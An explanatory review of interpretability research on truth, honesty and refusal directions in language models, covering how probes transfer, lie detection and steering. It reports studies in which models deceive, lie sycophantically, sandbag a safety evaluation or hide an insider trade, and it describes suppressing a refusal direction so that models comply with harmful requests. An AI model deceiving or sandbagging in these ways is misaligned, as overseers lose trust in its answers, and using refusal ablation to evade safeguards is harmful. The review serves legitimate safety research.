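Bürger and colleagues studied only layer 12. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, fitted a probe at every layer of four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. Their main results come from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers. Probes fitted to affirmative statements about cities were nearly perfect on such statements from layer 4 onward. On the negated versions, the same probes had an AUROC of about 0 in layers 4 to 10, so they ranked almost every false statement above almost every true one. In the middle layers, the probes worked on both affirmative and negated statements.

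The two-direction account explains this if f shrinks relative to g through the model's layers. Poulis and colleagues measured how much of the truth-related variation in the activations each direction accounts for. These shares should be roughly proportional to the squared lengths in the example above. At layer 7 the shares were about 0.38 for f and 0.1 for g, so a probe fitted to affirmative statements should classify negated ones backwards. At layer 12 both were about 0.33, so the probe should do no better than chance on negated statements. By layer 16, g had the larger share. Marks and Tegmark had seen something similar in LLaMA-2 13B, where the directions for cities and negated cities pointed opposite ways in early layers, then lay at right angles, and finally pointed the same way.

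Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-direction structure is a stage in the model's processing rather than a lasting property of how it represents truth. This supports the idea of a general truth direction, because it suggests that the part that flips under negation matters less in later layers. It also means that a direction's failure to transfer at one layer is weak evidence that the model has no general direction.

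The type of task matters too. The truth of equations became readable much later in the network than the truth of statements about cities, which makes sense if the model has to work out the sum first. In a counting task, truth was harder to read when the list was longer. When the statement was "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille", probes did almost perfectly from fairly early on, perhaps because the model only has to check that both cities are in France. With five cities in the list, a probe fitted to that same task reached an AUROC of only 0.82, and one fitted to the two-city task reached 0.57. Most of the drop occurred between two cities and three, where checking that every city is in France would no longer be enough.

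The 0.82 on the five-city task may reflect that the model hadn't finished counting by the end of the sentence, which would leave less information about truth for any probe to read. The two-city probe's 0.57 is a failure of transfer, because a better direction existed. Transfer from arithmetic was mixed. At layer 25, probes fitted to one-step equations averaged 0.96 on the factual statements, but probes fitted to two-step equations stayed below 0.65 on three-step ones. Harder statements in these experiments were also longer, so length may explain part of the decline.

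Even the wording around a statement can change the direction. Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it. For simple factual statements, the truth direction was then almost at right angles to the one found without this wording, and probes fitted without it did much worse at some layers. Different instructions to judge a statement gave similar directions and improved transfer. Probes fitted to two-step equations had carried over weakly to facts, but with these instructions they averaged 0.96 on facts. Adding random words or "Read the following sentence" also changed the direction somewhat but didn't improve transfer in the same way.

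Most truth directions come from bare statements, while people use assistants by giving them instructions. If one short question can turn the direction this far, researchers can't assume that a direction found in bare statements is the one active when a model answers a user. That weakens the link between probe results and truthful behavior. It also complicates any comparison with helpfulness, because helpfulness only makes sense when there is a request.

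### More capable models have more consistent directions

In Marks and Tegmark's experiments, transfer improved with model size. The 7-billion-parameter model grouped number comparisons by surface features, such as whether they contained the word "eighty". The 13-billion-parameter model separated true from false, but in opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than". In the 70-billion-parameter model, one direction separated true from false for both kinds of comparison.

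Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, tested this on eight Llama models. They fitted probes to affirmative statements on one subject and tested them on the negated versions, for six subjects in turn:

| Model | Subjects on which probes carried over to negation |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, base and chat versions | 0 of 6 |
| Llama-2-13B, base and chat versions | 4 of 6 |
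| Llama-3.1-8B, base and instruct versions | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, base version | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, instruct version | 6 of 6 |

The trend is clear, but the standard for success was low. Bao and colleagues counted any AUROC above 0.5, so a probe barely better than guessing would pass. They also picked one layer per model. For Llama-3.1-8B they picked layer 12, which is about where Poulis and colleagues found g and f equally strong in the instruct version. That makes it about the worst layer for finding clear transfer in either direction. A later layer might have given six out of six, so the smaller models may have a general truth direction that appears later in the network. This probably doesn't fully explain the Llama-2-7B result, though. When Bao and colleagues compared that model's layers, they found a clear peak in the separation of true from false only for Spanish words.

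Some lies also seem easier to detect in more capable models. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested four detectors on 31 open models. When a prompt had led the model to lie, all four performed better on more capable models. But the detectors that relied on activations or output probabilities performed much worse on models trained to lie.

Bao and colleagues tested whether a probe with thousands of weights could find a "truth direction" in almost anything. They replaced the trained weights of Llama-3.1-8B with random ones, and probes for statements about animals then had AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 for the trained model. So the probes depend on something the model acquired in training.

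The same researchers found that probes fitted to simple statements could also work on exam questions and trivia. On a large set of multiple-choice exam questions covering 57 subjects, these probes generally ranked answers better than probes fitted to the exam questions themselves. The simple statements were about things like cities and chemical symbols, while the exams included expert material, so this is probably the best sign in these experiments that a truth direction can cover many subjects. It also suggests that using clean examples matters more than using examples that resemble the test.

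Filtering answers with a probe gave only a modest benefit in practice. Llama-3.1-8B answered 55.3% of trivia questions correctly. Bao and colleagues kept only the 80.3% of answers that a probe classified as true, and 64.1% of those were correct. These figures imply that the probe kept about 93% of the correct answers but also about 65% of the wrong ones. Some of those wrong answers may be ones that the model represents as true, rather than errors by the probe. Bao and colleagues think their probes probably pick up a mixture of what is true and what people widely believe.

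### Where a truth direction could come from

The pretraining argument was that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, so a model that tracks truth can predict text better. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) turned this argument into a model small enough to analyze. It reads four-token sequences made up of a subject and an attribute, then a second subject and attribute, such as France, Paris, Churchill, British. With probability ρ both attributes are correct, and otherwise both are random.

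If the model reads "France, Rome", it can infer that the sequence is false and that it shouldn't bet heavily on "British" after "Churchill". When there are many possible attributes, tracking truth in this way lowers the average loss on the last token by

H(ρ) = −ρ log ρ − (1 − ρ) log(1 − ρ).

With logarithms to base 2, this is a full bit when half the sequences are true, but only about 0.08 bits when 99% are.

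Even that small incentive was enough for a truth direction to form. With ρ at 0.99, the model memorized the facts within about 1,000 batches. It then predicted the correct attribute whether or not the sequence had started with a falsehood. At around 7,500 batches, a truth direction appeared quite suddenly, and at about the same time the model became less confident after false statements. The direction still appeared when only one sequence in a thousand was false, but not when all were true.

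The mechanism compares what the model predicted with what appears in the text. In the simplest version, "France" adds a component for the predicted attribute, Paris, and subtracts one for France itself. "Paris" adds a component for France and subtracts one for Paris. These components cancel after "France, Paris", but after "France, Rome" all four remain. If each has length 1, their sum has length √(1 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 2.

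At this point the activations for true and false pairs differ in length, but there is no truth direction, because the leftovers point a different way for each false pair. The direction comes from normalization, a standard step that rescales activations to a fixed length. Suppose every activation also contains a constant part of length 1. A true pair then gives (1, 0), while false pairs give (1, 2) or (1, −2), depending on which way the leftovers point. No single direction separates the true case from both false ones, since it lies between them. Dividing each by its length gives (1, 0) for the true pair and about (0.45, 0.89) or (0.45, −0.89) for the false ones. The first number is now larger for the true pair than for either false one, so it is enough to separate them. Ravfogel and colleagues proved that their simplified model has no linear separator without normalization, and in the trained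 version probes worked only after that step.

For the mechanism to matter in real models, falsehoods have to cluster in real text. Ravfogel and colleagues looked at events mentioned in 2,913 news articles. Annotators had labeled about 2% of the events as certainly false. Two events from the same article were both labeled false about twice as often as chance would predict. This is fairly weak support, because such labels normally mark events that an article says did not happen, like a strike that never took place, and an article can report those accurately.

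In a more direct test, Llama-3-8B completed a sentence about which language someone speaks after two others of the same kind. The probability of the correct answer was about 4.5 times lower when the first two sentences were false than when they were true. Adding the truth direction, computed as a mass-mean difference, tended to raise that probability again. The model therefore seems to use something like this direction to track whether the text it's continuing is reliable. None of this shows that real models compute truth through the same cancellation, which Ravfogel and colleagues present as one possible mechanism.

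The toy model also doesn't show whether a truth direction carries over between kinds of relation, which matters most for generalization, because its facts all involve a single kind. When Ravfogel and colleagues moved to ordinary sentences, they trained each small model on one relation at a time, such as where people work, and left transfer between relations for later. The same incentive should favor a shared direction when true statements about different subjects appear together, but they haven't shown that training finds one. In the toy model, "true" means the attribute that usually follows a subject in the training data, so a mistake that most writers share would count as true.

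## Is there one general truth direction or many narrow ones?

Probes that work on statements about cities often work on Spanish words too. But probes often failed to carry over when researchers tested trivia, word problems and movie reviews, and several groups concluded that models have many separate representations of truth. The hope that training on a few subjects could make a model truthful on the rest depends on a shared direction. If models have only narrow directions, each subject might need its own training, and truthfulness would have less of an advantage over helpfulness.

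### The case for many directions

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, fitted probes to predict whether models' own answers were correct. They tested four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on ten datasets, covering trivia, math, common-sense puzzles and the sentiment of movie reviews. The results depended heavily on which token they probed. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", the best token was "Hartford". For one version of Mistral-7B answering trivia, probing the answer itself gave an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.71 at the end of the response.

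On other datasets, most of these probes still scored above 0.5, but they rarely beat a simpler method that uses only the probabilities the model gave to the words of its answer. The exceptions were mostly pairs of tasks that need similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions. Orgad and colleagues concluded that models have "multiple, distinct notions of truth".

This comparison may be too strict. A model probably gives a higher probability to an answer that it represents as true, so subtracting whatever its output probabilities predict could remove part of a general truth signal.

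A low transfer score can also mean that the new data contains little information for a probe to find. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) proposes comparing each probe's score with a floor, which is what simple features of the input already predict, and a ceiling, which is the best possible score given all the information in the input. In one experiment, a probe's score fell from 0.64 to 0.40 when the data changed. The ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, and the probe recovered about the same share of the range between floor and ceiling as before.

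That explanation doesn't work for the results in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2025), because the study compared each transferred probe with one fitted to the target task. It used seven datasets covering general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and math, and mainly tested the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5, an open model from Alibaba. Probes transferred well among the general-knowledge datasets, but mostly poorly between general knowledge, biology and math.

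They also measured the cosine similarity between probes, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. Most pairs scored below 0.5. The probes for two sets of general-knowledge questions scored above 0.7, and each worked well on the other set. The researchers then trained a probe on six tasks and tested it on the seventh, where it did much worse than a probe trained on that task. Even the best weighted combination of the six separate probes, chosen with labels from the seventh task, did worse than the probe trained on it.

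### Correct answers and true statements

The probes from Orgad's and Azizian's groups predict whether a model's own answer is correct, which is harder than predicting whether a simple statement it reads is true. Poulis and colleagues distinguish these two kinds of research. Huben's objection to CCS applies to research on the model's own answers: if the model believes something false, a probe that correctly detects that belief is scored as wrong. To predict correctness, a probe has to detect signs that the model is unsure, and these could easily be different for trivia and algebra.

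*Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) describes two such signals. When a model has the relevant knowledge, the signal mostly depends on information passing from the question to the answer. When the model lacks that knowledge, as is more common with obscure people and places, the signal comes from patterns in the answer itself. Both signals could exist alongside a single truth direction, so the failures of correctness probes are better evidence against a general error detector than against a general representation of truth.

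This doesn't explain every failure. Poulis and colleagues' counting probe did badly on longer lists of cities, even though it was tested on ready-made statements rather than the model's own answers.

### Training on more kinds of task

In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) suspected that earlier probes had failed on new tasks because their training data had too little variety. They first fitted a probe to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. It correctly classified 82.3% of answers to held-out TruthfulQA questions, but only 54.4% on average across eight other datasets, where guessing would give 50%. Asking the model whether each answer was correct gave 63.3%.

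They then trained a probe on 41 datasets and tested it on the same eight datasets, which covered tasks not in the training data: sentence completion, short factual questions and summarization. Accuracy rose to about 70%. About ten examples per dataset were enough, and adding datasets helped more than adding examples.

Testing a probe on new kinds of task matters because it can do well on all its training tasks without finding anything they share. Suppose truth moves activations along one axis in trivia, (1, 0), and along another in algebra, (0, 1). A probe along their sum, (1, 1), would work on both, but there would be no reason to expect it to work on a third task. Azizian and colleagues found that a probe trained on all seven of their tasks did nearly as well as the seven specialist probes, and that adding the specialists worked about as well. They read this as a sign that the directions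 are orthogonal, since orthogonal probes don't interfere when added.

Liu and colleagues' probe worked on new kinds of task, so it probably found something the tasks share, but it was far from reliable. It also combined activations from many places in the model, so it wasn't a single direction at one layer. GPT-4 wrote many of the wrong answers, while the right ones generally came from the original datasets, so the probe may have picked up a difference in style.

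### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lying

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) argues that some directions separate true from false in every domain, some in several, and some in only one. A probe fitted to a single domain mixes these directions, so it can fail in other domains even when a general direction exists.

For example, suppose true statements have +1 on a general feature and +3 on a local one in one domain, and false statements have −1 and −3. A mass-mean probe then gives the local feature three times the weight of the general one. In a second domain, the general feature works as before, but the local feature is +3 when the user is an expert and −3 otherwise. A true statement made to a non-expert scores 1 − 9 = −8, and a false one made to an expert scores −1 + 9 = 8. The probe misclassifies half the statements, although the general feature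 alone would classify them all correctly.

To test their hypothesis, Ying and colleagues built datasets for five kinds of truth:

| Kind | True example | False example |
|---|---|---|
| Definitional | A triangle has three sides | A triangle has four sides |
| Empirical | Humans have 23 pairs of chromosomes | Humans have 24 pairs of chromosomes |
| Logical | 99 < 100 | 99 < 90 |
| Fictional | Peter Pan can fly | Peter Pan cannot fly |
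| Ethical | Calling a harmful act wrong | Calling a harmful act not wrong |

Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote about 1,200 claims of each kind except the ethical ones, and the researchers removed poor examples. The ethical claims came from an existing collection of short descriptions of behavior.

They added two kinds of lying. For sycophantic lying, they asked the model a multiple-choice science question and recorded its answer, say A. They then asked again, this time including a biography of a user with relevant expertise who believed the answer was D. If the model switched to D, they counted this as a lie. The honest comparison used the same question and biography, but the user believed the answer was A and the model answered A. The model agreed with the user in both cases, so a probe couldn't succeed just by detecting agreement.

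Ying and colleagues call the other kind expectation-inverted lying. Here the prompt asked the model to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world. Because the user then expects false statements, the researchers labeled the true ones as lies.

The main experiments used Llama-3.3-70B. A probe trained on any of the five kinds of truth worked well on the other four. For instance, a probe trained on definitional truth had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical truth. But these probes scored only about 0.55 on both kinds of lying, barely better than guessing. A probe trained on all the domains together did well on each, including both kinds of lying.

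This last result shows that general truth directions exist, as Ying and colleagues claim, in the sense that one direction separates the labels in every domain. But this probe was trained on examples from every domain, so its direction could be a sum of narrow ones, like that of the (1, 1) probe for trivia and algebra. The good transfer among the five kinds of truth is better evidence of something shared, because there the probe was tested on a domain it wasn't trained on.

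The sycophancy result also depends on what the model believes when it gives its second answer. An expert's opinion is evidence, so it may have changed the model's belief. If it did, "D" is an honest answer and a truth probe should not flag it. The model switched in only 8.5% of cases, more often when it had been unsure at first, which fits this explanation. But the researchers got similar results when they kept only questions the model had first answered confidently, or only those it had first answered correctly. A probe fitted to the sycophancy data also distinguished switched answers from honest ones with an AUROC above 0.95, so the model still represents some difference between them. This might be a belief that the user is wrong, or only a trace of the answer it would otherwise have given.

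When truth probes fail on sycophancy, it is a particular problem for comparing truthfulness with helpfulness, because sycophancy is where telling the truth and pleasing the user most clearly conflict.

### When a model is told to lie

In the expectation-inverted dataset, true statements are labelled "lie", so a probe that perfectly tracked literal truth would rank every statement the wrong way round and score 0, while one that perfectly tracked whether the model was doing what the user expected would score 1. The actual score was about 0.55, so the probe tracked neither well. The instruction to play a dishonest person seems to have changed the activations so much that the probe no longer tracked even literal truth.

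In the other direction, a probe fitted to expectation-inverted lying scored about 0.28 on the five kinds of truth. Reversing its answers would give about 0.72, so it partly tracked literal truth in reverse. The probe trained on everything had to score true statements as honest after an ordinary prompt and as lies after the dishonest one. It therefore tracks something closer to whether a statement is honest in its context, and can't be tracking whether the statement is true about the world.

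In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) studied the same problem with direct instructions. They asked models to label factual statements "True" or "False" and either told them to answer honestly, told them to be deceptive and answer incorrectly, or gave no instruction about honesty. Llama-3.1-8B labeled 97% of simple affirmative statements correctly with no instruction about honesty and 10% when told to deceive, but Mistral-7B still got 92% right when told to deceive.

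Long and colleagues probed Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B and found that linear probes could predict the coming answer under all three instructions. When the model was about to call a true statement false, the probe predicted "False". They infer that the model keeps the fact and only changes which word it selects in later layers. But they fitted separate probes for each instruction. If a model reverses nearly every answer, a probe that predicts its answers is a truth probe with the sign changed, so this experiment can't show whether the probes detect truth or the coming answer. They also probed the last token before the answer, where Marks and Tegmark had found that activations probably encode what the model is about to output.

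The deceptive instruction changes the model's internal activations as well as its final word. Long and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. The average features under the honest and neutral instructions were almost the same, with a cosine similarity above 0.95. The deceptive instruction shifted them sharply, mainly around layers 10 to 16 of Llama's 32.

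In practice, a model might deceive to reach a goal without being told to lie. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) summarizes a test of probes on this kind of deception by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) at the AI safety organization Apollo Research. They fitted probes to Llama-3.3-70B and tested them on situations unlike the probes' training data, including one where the model concealed insider trading and another where it deliberately did badly on a safety evaluation (sandbagging). Logistic regression was the best method for telling deceptive responses from unrelated conversations, but the methods performed about equally well at telling deceptive responses from honest ones.

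According to Ying and colleagues, that work used simple factual claims as training data. If so, something learned from ordinary falsehoods carries over to fairly elaborate deception. Ying and colleagues' own probes also carried over to most of the deception tests they borrowed from earlier work. But a probe that passes several tests can still miss other kinds of lies. Their probes and the earlier ones both failed on sycophantic and expectation-inverted lying, and Cooney's detectors had done much worse on models trained to lie.

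### Are the directions really at right angles?

Cosine similarity can make directions look less related than they are, so a low value doesn't show whether a direction will transfer. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) fitted directions to three multiple-choice tests: science questions, high-school biology, and TruthfulQA. In two small models, every pair of directions had an absolute cosine similarity below 0.15. Picking answers with the science direction was still 6 to 20 percentage points more accurate in related exam subjects than using the model's own probabilities, but the direction failed on TruthfulQA.

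Ordinary cosine similarity counts every dimension of the activations equally. But Llama-3.3-70B's activations have 8,192 dimensions, and Ying and colleagues found that nearly all the variation in their data lay in fewer than 100. A probe's weights in the other dimensions hardly affect its scores, but they do affect its angle with other probes. The researchers therefore weighted the comparison by Σ, the covariance of the test activations, which records how much the activations vary in each direction:

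cos_Σ(w₁, w₂) = w₁ᵀΣw₂ / √(w₁ᵀΣw₁ · w₂ᵀΣw₂).

Suppose activations have two dimensions that vary independently, the first with variance 100 and the second with variance 0.01. Two probes with weights w₁ = (1, 3) and w₂ = (1, −3) have an ordinary cosine similarity of (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8, so they seem to point in nearly opposite directions. Weighting each dimension by its variance raises the similarity to (100 − 0.09)/(100 + 0.09), or about 0.998. The two probes give almost the same scores because the dimension on which their weights differ barely varies.

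Across pairs of domains, the weighted measure explained 98% of the variance in transfer AUROC, compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity. Azizian and colleagues' correlation of 0.59 between cosine similarity and transfer corresponds to 35% of the variance. Transfer between definitional and empirical truth was almost perfect, even though their ordinary cosine similarity was near zero.

The 98% figure is less remarkable than it sounds, because the weighted cosine is the correlation between two probes' scores on the test data. One probe was fitted to the test domain and is nearly perfect there, so another probe whose scores closely follow it will usually be accurate too. The measure also requires a probe already fitted to the new domain, so researchers can't use it to predict whether a detector will work where they have no labels.

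It undermines the argument that, because ordinary probes are orthogonal, truth must have separate representations. But it doesn't explain away the transfer failures, because Azizian and colleagues measured those directly.

### Removing directions from the model's activations

Two domains can transfer well without sharing everything. To look for both general and narrow directions, Ying and colleagues fitted a probe to all domains at once, removed its direction from the activations, fitted another probe to what was left, and repeated the process. The first direction's accuracy ranged from 85% on logical claims to 100% on insider trading. The next four also worked across all the domains, so several orthogonal directions could each be taken for "the" general truth direction.

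They then removed these directions, along with others that worked on groups of domains, and fitted a new probe to each domain. The new probes were still accurate on their own domain, but most did little better than guessing on other domains. Bürger and colleagues had found the same kind of leftover information for statements about cities.

In a second experiment, Ying and colleagues erased everything a linear probe could use to recognize truth in one domain. Probes for the other domains still worked perfectly on their own domains. They fell to chance on the erased domain, as expected, but they also stopped working on some of the remaining domains. The researchers then calculated the simplest arrangement of shared directions that would produce this pattern. Most of the weight went to directions shared by three to six domains, rather than by all of them or only one.

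These experiments are good evidence that a model's activations differ in many ways between true and false statements, but weaker evidence that each difference represents truth. Gemini wrote most of the claims, so a narrow direction might detect a pattern in how Gemini turns true sentences into false ones. The broader directions are harder to explain this way, at least where they also work on deception tests that don't contain such sentences.

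### What changes after pretraining

The pretraining argument predicts that a general truth direction exists before anyone trains the model to be an assistant. Ying and colleagues compared base models, which have had only pretraining, with the chat versions made from them. They fitted probes to definitional, empirical, logical and fictional truth and tested them on sycophantic lying:

| Model | Base version | Chat version |
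|---|---|---|
| Llama-70B | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| Llama-8B | 0.74 | 0.59 |

Post-training seems to move the representation of sycophantic lying away from that of other falsehoods. The researchers found a similar shift in a smaller Llama model and in two Qwen models, though in the Qwen models it appeared only when they penalized large probe weights more heavily. They suggest the shift may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic than base models.

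The direction of the change is consistent, but the explanation is speculative. Even in the base models, the probes missed a lot of sycophancy. The test cases came from models' own answers, so the base and chat versions may have supplied different examples. Post-training also changes many things at once, so these results don't isolate the effect of rewarding helpfulness. A better test would train one copy of a base model to please users and another to correct them, then check whether only the first copy's representations move apart.

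### Does a general direction affect what a model says?

To find out whether a model uses these directions, Ying and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B while it considered 1,024 factual questions. For each question they compared the correct answer, a⁺, with a wrong answer of the same type, a⁻, such as another person's name. They measured

log P(a⁺) − log P(a⁻)

before and after adding a truth direction at layer 15.

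Most of the 14 narrow directions helped, with an average change of +0.05 in the log odds of the right answer over the wrong one, which multiplies the odds by about 1.05. The general direction slightly lowered the log odds, by 0.07, which multiplies the odds by about 0.93. It raised the probability of both answers, but raised the wrong one more. The effects were largest on questions where the model already strongly favored the right answer, so the steering mostly changed the model's confidence rather than correcting its mistakes.

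Ying and colleagues suggest that general directions may be good for monitoring a model but not for controlling it, perhaps because a general direction is only a sum of narrow ones that the model uses separately. The experiment gives this idea limited support. Their general direction came partly from sycophancy data, and the narrow sycophancy direction did even more harm than the general one. The general direction may therefore have failed because of the sycophancy data rather than because it was general.

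Another group reported much larger effects in 2026 when they steered Llama-3.3-70B toward honesty. They wrote 50 scenarios and had the model respond to each under two sets of instructions, one honest and one malicious. A linear classifier that separated the two sets of responses supplied a single direction, which they applied at layer 26. They adjusted only tokens whose activations fell on the dishonest side of the classifier's boundary. The same direction then worked in several quite different settings:

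| Test | Without steering | With steering |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty on MASK, where the model is under pressure to contradict its beliefs | 53.6% | 81.2% |
| Wins for honest players in the game Among Us, where the steered impostors need to lie | 49% | 95% |
| Hidden behaviors found by an investigator in models trained to conceal them | about 40% | about 85% |
| Honesty on MASK after training on risky financial advice had made the model broadly misaligned | 46.2% | 79.4% |

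In the last two tests, the direction came from the original model and still worked after further training changed the model. This is some of the best evidence that an honesty direction can carry over to new situations and change what a model says.

Steering also made the model's responses to ordinary requests worse. An automated judge preferred them to the unsteered model's only about 9% of the time, where 50% would mean no loss of quality. Damage on that scale could by itself make a model lose at Among Us. But a version of the method that moved activations less when they were near the boundary won about 42% of these comparisons, and still raised honesty on MASK to 75.5% and the honest players' win rate to 80%. Damage to the model's general abilities therefore probably explains only part of the effect.

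The choice of layer could also explain some of the disagreement. In *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models*, Góral, Winkels and Basart (2025) steered seven models with between 1 and 14 billion parameters, either at one layer or across many layers with the strongest push in the middle. Some of their results on MASK were:

| Model | No steering | One layer | Many layers |
|---|---|---|---|
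| Qwen-2.5-7B | 27.0 | 24.4 | 33.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 23.4 | 20.9 | 30.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 18.9 | 40.7 | 32.9 |

Steering one layer lowered honesty in both of these Qwen models, while steering multiple layers raised it. The reported gains may be slightly too high, because the researchers chose their settings on a quarter of the benchmark and then reported results for all of it. Still, a small negative effect from steering one layer, as in Ying and colleagues' experiment, doesn't rule out that a model uses a general direction.

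More importantly, the two experiments measured different things. Ying and colleagues fitted their directions largely to true and false content and checked whether steering helped a model favor correct facts. The honesty-steering group compared a model's responses under honest and malicious instructions, then checked whether steering stopped it from hiding or contradicting what it represented as true. The direction this second group found might represent something like "I am deceiving someone". Removing it could make a model much more honest without improving its answers to trivia questions. Pushing toward "this statement is true" might do little for a model that already represents the truth but has an incentive to hide it.

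The results therefore don't contradict each other, but they suggest that a general honesty direction may be more useful than a general truth direction. Researchers could test this by applying Ying and colleagues' general truth direction to MASK and the honesty direction to factual questions, using the same model and choosing the best layers for each. They should also include sycophancy, which none of the four honesty-steering tests isolates and which is the hardest for truth probes to detect.

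## Do helpfulness and harmlessness have general directions too?

A general truth direction gives truthfulness an advantage over helpfulness and harmlessness only if models represent those two less generally. Researchers have used much the same methods to look for directions for both, and their clearest result concerns refusal, the usual proxy for harmlessness.

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they found a direction by subtracting the average activation on harmless instructions from the average on harmful ones, as Marks and Tegmark had done with true and false statements. When they suppressed this direction, the models largely stopped refusing harmful requests. When they added it, the models refused harmless requests too. For example, one model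 declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

Steering experiments give stronger evidence for a general refusal direction than for a general truth direction. Ying and colleagues' general truth direction barely changed a model's answers to factual questions, while Arditi and colleagues' refusal direction changed how models responded to almost any request. But refusals are also much easier to produce, because the same apology works for nearly every request, while a true answer needs different words for every question. Arditi and colleagues also fitted their direction to a mixture of many kinds of harmful request, so new harmful requests differ less from the requests it was fitted to than Spanish words differ from number comparisons.

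Arditi and colleagues didn't know what the direction represents, and suggested it could be something like "harm" or "danger". Suppressing it mostly had little effect on tests of knowledge and math, but it lowered TruthfulQA scores by 1.0 to 3.5 points in the largest model from each of five families. They think this happened because TruthfulQA covers conspiracies and stereotypes, which are close to subjects that models refuse to discuss, in which case part of a TruthfulQA score reflects caution.

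### Does the refusal direction carry over?

*Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) tested whether refusal directions transfer between languages. A direction from German, Chinese or Thai also controlled refusal in the other languages. Suppressing any of the three made models comply with roughly 90% or more of harmful requests. But the models already refused reliably in all three source languages.

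Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, for which models have much less training text. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model refused far less often in these languages than in English, where it complied with only 5% of harmful requests. Adding the English refusal direction helped in all three:

| Language | Harmful requests the model complied with | After adding the English refusal direction |
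|---|---|---|
| Belarusian | 24% | 1% |
| Bashkir | 88% | 41% |
| Tajik | 92% | 43% |

The refusal direction therefore worked in languages that refusal training had mostly not reached. Without intervention, the model complied with nearly everything in Tajik, even though it had a direction that could have made it refuse more than half the time. The same gap appears with truth, where a model can represent something generally without acting on it generally.

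Directions fitted to Bashkir or Tajik, however, had little effect in any language once Ivanova allowed for how often the model already complied, probably because the model so rarely refuses in those languages. Harmful and harmless prompts in Bashkir differ in content, but the model rarely refuses either, so subtracting one average from the other can't isolate refusal. A researcher who looked only at Bashkir might conclude that the model has no refusal direction. Some searches for truth directions may have failed for a similar reason.

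In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) fitted a separate direction to each of 11 kinds of refusal, including declining to write hate speech, pointing out that a question lacks necessary information, and explaining that a chatbot has no body. In a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, most pairs of directions had a cosine similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, and several were nearly perpendicular. Yet steering along any of them had almost the same effect on how often the model refused. The choice of direction mainly changed the style of the refusal, such as whether the model cited a policy or asked for clarification.

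Suppressing the direction for safety refusals didn't remove all other kinds of refusal. The model still refused about 30% to 50% of requests that were incomplete or beyond its abilities. Joad and colleagues then used sparse autoencoders to look for individual features, and found a core shared by many kinds of refusal and a long tail specific to particular styles. *Minionese* (2026), a paper on multilingual safety, describes work by Wollschläger and colleagues that also found families of directions that can control refusal. Refusal therefore looks somewhat like truth, with some broadly shared directions and many narrower ones.

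### Knowing that a request is harmful

When Joad and colleagues steered a model toward refusal, it refused more harmless requests as well as more harmful ones. The direction makes a model refuse, but it doesn't help the model distinguish requests it should refuse from those it should answer, and harmlessness requires both.

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, a 2025 paper by Zhao and colleagues, looked for a harmfulness direction separate from refusal. At the last word of the user's request, the model's activations grouped by whether the request was harmful. At the end of the formatting that follows the request, just before the model answers, they grouped by whether the model was going to refuse, so harmful requests that the model was about to accept were grouped with harmless ones.

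To check that the two directions do different things, Zhao and colleagues took harmless requests and added a question about whether the request could cause harm. The model normally answered "No". Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No". The first result is good evidence that the harmfulness direction affects the model's judgment, but the second is weaker evidence that the refusal direction doesn't. A commenter on the researchers' summary noticed that "refusal" in this test meant answering "No" rather than declining to answer. If the refusal direction just favors words like "No" and "Sorry", the answer would have stayed at "No" whatever the model judged. The researchers agreed that the direction may work at this shallow level.

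They also found that harmfulness directions varied across categories of risk, while refusal directions were more consistent. So refusing seems to be the part of harmlessness that generalizes best, and recognizing harm seems to depend more on the subject. Truth directions are more like harmfulness directions than refusal directions, in that they represent what a text says rather than what the model is about to do.

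Probes for harmful requests can fail badly on new data. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, fitted probes to tell one collection of harmful requests from a collection of ordinary ones. The probes were above 98% accurate on held-out requests from the same collections, but never above 44% on harmful requests from other collections. In the worst case, a probe on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model flagged about 0.5% of the new harmful requests but 5.4% of a new set of harmless ones.

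The researchers then replaced the harmful content of each request with something harmless but kept its structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged most of these requests as harmful. When GPT-4o reworded the harmless requests, the probes usually classified them correctly. The probes had mostly learned how people phrase harmful requests. A simple classifier that only counted words and short phrases had done nearly as well as the probes on the original collections.

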